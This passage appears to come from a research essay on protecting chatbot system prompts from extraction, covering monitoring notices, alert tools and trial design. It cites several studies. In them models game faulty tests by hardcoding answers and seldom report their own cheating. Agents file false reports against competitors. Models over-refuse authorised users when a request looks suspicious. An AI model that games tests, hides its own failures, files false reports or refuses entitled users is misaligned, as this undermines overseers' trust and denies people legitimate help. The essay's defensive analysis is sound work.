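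He couldn't randomise who heard the news, so other events may have contributed to the fall. But Citizen Lab reports that traffic fell more for topics that survey respondents had rated as especially privacy-sensitive. This supports surveillance as the cause, because a general loss of interest in terrorism wouldn't obviously produce that pattern.

Reading about car bombs on Wikipedia was legal, and nobody had threatened readers with a penalty, yet some seem to have stayed away. The intruders in the banner experiments kept coming, and that contrast should worry operators. People may fear a government much more than a bookshop, though, so an operator shouldn't expect a notice about its chatbot to drive away a fifth of its users.

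Chatbot users have their own reasons for caution, since they type questions in their own words, often into an account linked to their name. In *New reasoning models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum about o1, one user said they were "a little afraid" to use it for help with writing in case it led to a ban. Another reported that a music-theory question had been flagged after they pasted a large block of code into the conversation, and asked whether to contact an administrator. These comments show that some people worried about penalties, but not how many did or how often they decided not to ask a question.

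Even slight reluctance among innocent users matters when extraction attempts are rare. If one session in 10,000 is an attempt, a million sessions contain 100 attempts, and a notice that halved them would prevent 50. If the same notice led 1% of innocent users to drop a question, almost 10,000 legitimate questions would go unasked, or about 200 for each attempt prevented. That might be acceptable for a service that guards bank records, but hardly for a bookshop protecting its house rules.

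### A trial that could settle the question

An operator with enough users could measure this by randomly assigning accounts to two groups. One group would see a prominent reminder about monitoring at the start of each chat, and the other would have only the usual privacy notice, which European law requires. Monitoring and blocking would be identical in both groups, so neither could explain a difference. Because both groups could find out about the monitoring, the trial would test only the effect of the reminder.

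Let *p*₀ be the share of sessions that contain an attempt without the reminder, and *p*₁ the share with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level, the number of sessions needed in each group is about:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)²

If one session in 10,000 is normally an attempt, this gives:

| Fall in attempts to detect | Sessions in each group | Expected attempts without reminder | Expected attempts with reminder |
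|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | About 174,000 | 17 | 4 |
| 50% | About 470,000 | 47 | 24 |
| 20% | About 3.5 million | 353 | 282 |
| 10% | About 14.9 million | 1,490 | 1,341 |

A service with a million sessions a day could collect enough data in one day to detect a halving in extraction attempts, although it should run the trial for longer to see whether the effect fades. A bookshop with 1,000 sessions a day would need about two and a half years to collect as much data.

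The calculation treats each session as independent, but sessions from one account tend to be alike. If each account has *m* sessions and the correlation between them is ρ, the operator should multiply the sample by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With five sessions per account and a correlation of 0.1, the 470,000 sessions become about 660,000. It would also be sensible to count accounts that make any attempt, rather than total attempts, because one person who makes 30 attempts could otherwise decide the result. Accounts that appear to belong together should go into the same group, or a distiller would see both versions.

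The operator also needs a way to count attempts that doesn't depend on its usual detector. Suppose each group makes 47 attempts. People who haven't seen the reminder ask bluntly, and the detector flags 90% of their attempts, or about 42. People who have seen it disguise their requests, and the detector flags only 45%, or about 21. The reminder would seem to have halved the number of attempts, when it had only changed their wording.

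Reading every session would solve this problem, but 940,000 sessions at two minutes each would take more than 31,000 hours. It takes less time to run several different detectors at low thresholds and have reviewers read everything that any of them marks, plus a random sample of the rest. The reviewers shouldn't know which group a session came from. The operator can plant disguised attempts to estimate how many attempts the whole process misses. Decoy credentials provide another check. An attempt to log in with one reveals a theft however the thief worded the request, but decoys don't reveal failed attempts to extract them.

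A smaller trial could resemble the banner experiments more closely by sending a warning only after a detector marks an account. If 9% of marked accounts belong to real extractors and 40% of those normally try again, further attempts will come from 3.6% of marked accounts. To detect whether warnings halve that share, the trial would need about 1,270 accounts in each group. It could show whether a warning makes people give up, but not whether a notice keeps them from starting. It would also send warnings to about ten innocent people for every extractor.

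Either trial should also record how many innocent users return, which takes far less data to measure than deterrence. If half of them normally return within a week, about 39,000 accounts in each group would be enough to detect a fall of one percentage point. An operator could therefore learn that its reminder was driving customers away well before it learned whether the reminder had deterred anyone.

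## Whether a model that can alert reviewers behaves differently under probing

An operator can also put a monitoring notice in the system prompt, where it becomes part of the model's input. The operator can also give the model an alert tool, a function that sends a message to human reviewers. The tool would require little extra computation, because the model already processes every message.

The value of such an arrangement depends on whether the notice changes what the model writes, whether the tool changes how much it leaks, and whether the model's alerts are accurate. Researchers have tested notices, though not on models that had secrets to protect. No published experiment seems to measure how an alert tool affects leakage or how accurate a model's alerts are during extraction attempts, so the evidence on both has to come from related topics.

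### Telling a model that it is being watched

In *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026) ran 100 debates, each with four copies of GPT-5.2 arguing for ten rounds about whether AI is conscious. They used five system prompts, which differed only in what they told the models about observation, and ran 20 debates with each. They measured vocabulary diversity, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, and calculated how much it rose between the first round and the last:

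| What the system prompt told the models | Average rise in vocabulary diversity |
|---|---|
| University researchers are monitoring and evaluating you | 24.9% |
| Unnamed observers are monitoring and evaluating you | 24.2% |
| An automated AI system is monitoring and evaluating you | 22.2% |
| Nobody is monitoring you | 20.6% |
| University researchers are your audience but aren't monitoring you | 17.7% |

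The differences were statistically significant overall (*p* = .031), but in pairwise comparisons the only significant difference was between monitoring by university researchers and the passive audience. The difference between monitored and unmonitored models, which matters most to an operator, was not significant. The models' arguments were also much the same in every condition.

Covas and Hidalgo Toledo report that they ran four of the conditions twice and that the averages agreed to within half a percentage point. Given how much the debates varied, chance alone should usually make two sets of 20 differ by one or two points, so the replication needs an independent check.

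The experiment used one model and an unusual topic. Some prompts also told the models that observers would evaluate how they described their own nature, which may have mattered more in a debate about AI consciousness than it would for a bookshop's chatbot. Above all, the models had no secret to protect, and a more varied vocabulary doesn't make a model better at protecting one. The results suggest that a notice can affect a model's style, but they aren't evidence that it reduces leaks. Operators should still test a chatbot with the system prompt used in the live service, because a line identifying the conversation as a test could change the result.

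### Telling a model what to look for

The nearest evidence on leakage comes from changes to a model's instructions. The *Just Ask* team tried to extract known system prompts from four models under three conditions: with no protection, with a plain order not to reveal the prompt, and with detailed instructions for recognising known extraction techniques and responding to them. The scores show how similar the extracted text was in meaning to the real prompt, with 1 as the maximum:

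| Model | No protection | Plain order | Instructions to recognise attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.612 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.578 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.651 |
| Average | 0.719 | 0.676 | 0.587 |

On average, the plain order reduced similarity by 6.0% and the detailed instructions reduced it by 18.4%. For Grok, the plain order produced most of the reduction. Extraction from Claude became slightly more accurate, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

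These figures don't mean that 18.4% fewer attempts succeeded. They are also hard to interpret because system prompts resemble one another. Over 90% of the prompts the team extracted in the wider study told the model to be helpful and avoid harm, so an extractor who guessed at a typical prompt might score well above zero. A score can also stay high when the extracted text is missing the one valuable sentence.

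Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, ran six attacks on GPT-4o with and without an instruction to ignore requests for the system prompt. The instruction's apparent effect depended heavily on the measure used. For their own attack, it reduced similarity of meaning by only 11%, from 81.4 to 72.6 out of 100. But the share of important keywords recovered, such as specialised terms and rules of behaviour, fell by 71%, from 49.9% to 14.6%. A plain instruction may therefore protect specific details better than the 6.0% in *Just Ask* suggests.

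Two of the less effective attacks recovered slightly more keywords when the instruction was present. Nobody had adapted any of the attacks to get around it, whereas a real extractor would probably try something else after a refusal. GPT-4o is also an old model.

Neither team tested monitoring, but their results suggest a complication in testing an alert tool. The tool's description has to tell the model what to report, so if leakage fell after an operator added the tool, the description might have caused the drop, rather than the ability to alert reviewers.

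### Refusing people who are entitled to an answer

Making a model more suspicious can make it less useful to legitimate users. Sam, Robey and colleagues built a test called PasswordEval from 500 invented scenarios in *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (2025). In each scenario, the system prompt contained a confidential fact, a password, and an instruction to reveal the fact only to users who gave the password.

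When users asked directly, GPT-4o never revealed the fact or the password to anyone who hadn't given the password, but it revealed the fact to only 83.4% of users who had. Gemini 2.5 Pro revealed it to 95.4%. The researchers then placed the same requests inside a standard jailbreak text. GPT-4o still revealed nothing to unauthorised users, but it answered only 37.8% of those with the correct password. OpenAI's o3 still answered 90.2% of them.

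The test may exaggerate how often models wrongly refused, because it marked answers correct only if they contained the fact word for word. On the other hand, each prompt included an example of correct behaviour, which reduced wrongful refusals by the GPT models. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

In these results, GPT-4o seems to have responded more to how suspicious the request looked than to whether the user was entitled to an answer. A model that used an alert tool in the same way might report a developer who pasted in a suspicious message and asked what the message was meant to do.

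### Giving a model a way to report

The closest test of an alert tool concerns reward hacking, in which a model passes a test by cheating, for example by writing the expected answers into a program instead of calculating them. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, gave eight models nine programming problems with faulty automatic tests, which could reject a correct solution. Some runs included a tool for reporting such faults to an independent authority, some included a written policy against cheating, and some included both. The table shows how often the models cheated in each set of 360 runs:

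| | No reporting tool | Reporting tool |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | 23.6% | 15.0% |
| Policy | 9.7% | 5.3% |

The tool was associated with less cheating whether or not the policy was present, but the policy alone worked better than the tool alone. One model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, cheated more often with either the tool or the policy than with neither. This may be chance, since it had only 45 runs in each condition, but an alert tool could make one model cheat more even if it reduces the average across models.

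Gomez acknowledges that the system prompt went beyond a neutral description of the tool by telling the models that reporting was "always preferable to gaming the tests". This instruction may account for some or all of the improvement.

An alert tool might also help less against extraction than against cheating on tests. When a faulty test stops a model from completing its task honestly, reporting the fault gives it an alternative to cheating. A model asked for a password can already refuse without an alert tool.

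Every problem was faulty, but the models used the tool to file reports in only 16.4% of runs without the policy and 26.4% with it. Gomez also used another language model to look for signs of the fault in each model's visible reasoning and code comments. In runs with the reporting tool, this check identified the fault 38.2% of the time, and adding the reports raised the figure to 48.3%. The reports alone identified the fault in only 21% of runs, so they were a useful supplement to the check but would have been a poor replacement for it.

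### Whether the alerts are accurate

Of the 154 reports in Gomez's experiment, 153 named the real fault, but this isn't evidence that false alarms would be rare on a chatbot. Every run that included the tool also included a fault, so the experiment didn't test whether the models would report a problem when there was none. Extraction attempts are so rare that even a 1% false positive rate would make nearly all of a model's alerts wrong.

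Accuracy can also suffer when a model gains from making false reports. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, simulated groups of AI agents that competed with one another and could report rule-breaking. Any report immediately removed the agent it named. Some agents ran on models that the researchers had trained on bad medical advice or insecure code, but not on anything related to reporting.

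In simulations of social media marketing and competing chatbot services, these agents filed many false reports against their competitors, and agents that followed the rules lost their places almost as fast as those that broke them. In a simulated fishery, where overfishing would reduce everyone's catch, the same kind of agent reported mostly real violations.

A bookshop's chatbot doesn't compete with its customers, so this motive for false reports should be absent. But Ye and Steinhardt's solution could still be useful. They scored each agent's reliability over time and penalised repeated false reports more heavily. Their best method halved the rate at which innocent agents lost their places, and still removed guilty ones at the same rate. An operator could similarly track the share of correct alerts from each model and application, and give low priority to alerts from those with a poor record.

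Outsiders could also cause false alerts by planting text in a document that leads the model to report every customer who asks about the document, filling the reviewers' queue. Reviewers should therefore see the original conversation and not rely on the model's description of it. Ordinary software should attach the conversation because, as Gomez warns, a model could fabricate the contents of a report.

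An alert can itself spread a secret. Sam and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash almost never gave away the password in its answers to unauthorised users, but often included it in summaries of its reasoning. A model might also repeat the password in an alert. Before an alert reaches the queue, software should replace any protected values it recognises.

### When a leak and a missed alert coincide

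Relying only on the model to alert reviewers is risky, because the text that persuades it to leak may also persuade it not to alert anyone. Suppose a user convinces the bookshop's chatbot that he works for the shop and is testing it. The chatbot shows him its system prompt and raises no alert, because an authorised test would give it nothing to report.

Suppose a model leaks in 10% of extraction attempts and fails to raise an alert in 20%. The number of unreported leaks depends on how far these failures overlap. Out of 1,000 attempts:

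| | Failures are independent | Failures overlap as much as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Leak, with an alert | 80 | 0 |
| Leak, without an alert | 20 | 100 |
| No leak, with an alert | 720 | 800 |
| No leak, without an alert | 180 | 100 |

Unreported leaks make up 2% of attempts if leaking and failing to report are independent, but 10% if they overlap completely. The model alerts reviewers to 800 attempts in both cases, so its overall recall of 80% can't be used to tell them apart. With complete overlap, the model alerts reviewers only to attempts that failed.

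For intermediate cases, let *L* be the probability of a leak, *M* the probability of a missed alert and ρ the correlation between them. Then:

share of attempts that are unreported leaks = *LM* + ρ√(*L*(1 − *L*)*M*(1 − *M*))

With the figures above, a correlation of 0.3 gives 5.6%, nearly three times the rate for independent failures.

In Gomez's results, the models cheated in 73 runs that included the reporting tool, but filed a report in only two of them. If cheating and reporting had been unrelated, about 14 of those runs would have included a report. Gomez interprets this as a benefit, because a model that reports a faulty test doesn't go on to cheat. The same pattern would be a serious problem for an operator that relies on alerts to find leaks, because most leaks would come without an alert. The comparison is loose, since the tool was for reporting faulty tests and not the model's own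 cheating.

A model may also leak a secret without any sign that would prompt an alert. The stories that Holtzman and West collected gave away a secret word without containing it. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) reports that even when a model correctly refuses to reveal a secret, its harmless replies carry some information about it.

A separate detector can reduce the overlap. A search for a known password, for example, works the same way whatever the user has told the model. If it finds 90% of leaks, unnoticed leaks fall from 10% of attempts to 1%, even in the worst case above. The benefit is smaller if the user can also persuade the model to disguise the password.

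### Silent and announced alerts

An alert can go only to reviewers, or the chatbot can also tell the user about it. A silent alert doesn't show an extractor which message caused it, and it lets reviewers see what the extractor tries next. But the conversation continues, and the chatbot may reveal the secret before anyone reads the alert. The operator can reduce this risk by having software respond immediately, for example by withholding confidential documents for the rest of the conversation.

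Announcing an alert might persuade a curious user to stop, and it gives an innocent one the chance to explain. But extractors can use it, like any warning, to learn when to change their wording. A false alert would also tell an innocent bookshop customer that they had been reported for an ordinary question, such as how to return a book.

Silent alerts are also hard to keep secret. The tool's name and description are normally part of the model's input, so someone who extracts the system prompt may extract them too. The model might also mention the alert in its reply, or take noticeably longer to reply when it uses the tool. An extractor who knows about the tool can try to talk the model out of using it. An operator should assume that extractors will find out about the tool. The operator can state in its general notice that the chatbot may refer conversations to reviewers, and still keep individual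 alerts silent.

An announcement might also affect the model, because the model processes it as part of the conversation before its next reply. It could make later refusals more likely or give the user something to argue with, but these effects appear to be untested.

### The missing experiment

An experiment could test notices and alert tools together by giving the same model four different system prompts:

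| | No alert tool | Working alert tool |
|---|---|---|
| No monitoring notice | A secret and an order not to reveal it | The same, plus the tool |
| Monitoring notice | The same, plus the notice | The same, plus the notice and the tool |

The notice and the tool's description should be as neutral as possible. The notice should say only that reviewers may read the conversation, and the description should say only that the tool sends them a message. Neither should describe extraction techniques, because the detailed instructions in *Just Ask* reduced extraction without any tool. The prompts without the alert tool should include an unrelated tool, such as one that looks up opening hours, with a description of the same length. Otherwise, a difference might come from having any extra tool.

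Researchers should write the extraction attempts in advance, ranging from blunt requests to conversations over several turns, and send the same ones to each version of the chatbot. Each version should also receive the same innocent messages that resemble attacks, such as those from a customer asking for the instructions for returning a book, a developer debugging the chatbot, or a user who gives the correct password. A second round could use attackers that adapt to refusals. This would be more realistic, but the results would be harder to compare because the versions would no longer receive identical messages.

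For every attempt, the researchers should record both whether the secret leaked and whether the model raised an alert, because separate totals would not show how often both happened. They should search replies for the secret in plain and encoded form, and test whether a reader can work it out from a reply that doesn't contain it. Shared wording is a poor measure of leakage. In an example from Li and colleagues, the real prompt told an agent to access a user's calendar, and a sentence telling it to *refuse* scored much higher on word overlap than an accurate paraphrase.

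Suppose the model leaks in 20% of attempts without the tool and 15% with it. The formula used for the trial of notices on people then gives about 900 attempts for each of the four versions of the prompt, or 3,600 in total. This is far fewer sessions than the trial on people needed, because the researchers supply the attempts themselves.

The researchers would need more attempts to find out whether the tool works only in combination with the notice. If leakage were 15% with both and 20% in the other three versions, they would need about 1,900 attempts per version.

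They should also use many different attempts instead of repeating a few of them hundreds of times. Gomez did 1,440 coding runs across the four main conditions but used only nine problems. Without the tool or policy, the rate of cheating ranged from 2.5% on one problem to 77.5% on another, so results from so few problems may not apply to new ones. Models also differ, so an operator would need to repeat the test before switching to a new model.

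If 15% of 900 attempts succeed, there will be 135 leaks to examine, enough to distinguish a model that reports most of its leaks from one that reports almost none. If the model reports 80% of them, the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way.

Measuring false alerts takes a larger sample. If the model raises no alerts in 900 innocent conversations, its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. At that rate, if one conversation in 10,000 is an extraction attempt and the model detects 80% of them, only about 2% of its alerts would be correct. If it raised no alerts in 3,000 innocent conversations, the upper limit on the false positive rate would fall to about 0.1%, and the worst case would rise to about 7% of alerts being correct. Most of these conversations should come from ordinary traffic, because a sample containing only messages that resemble attacks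 would exaggerate how often the model reports innocent people.
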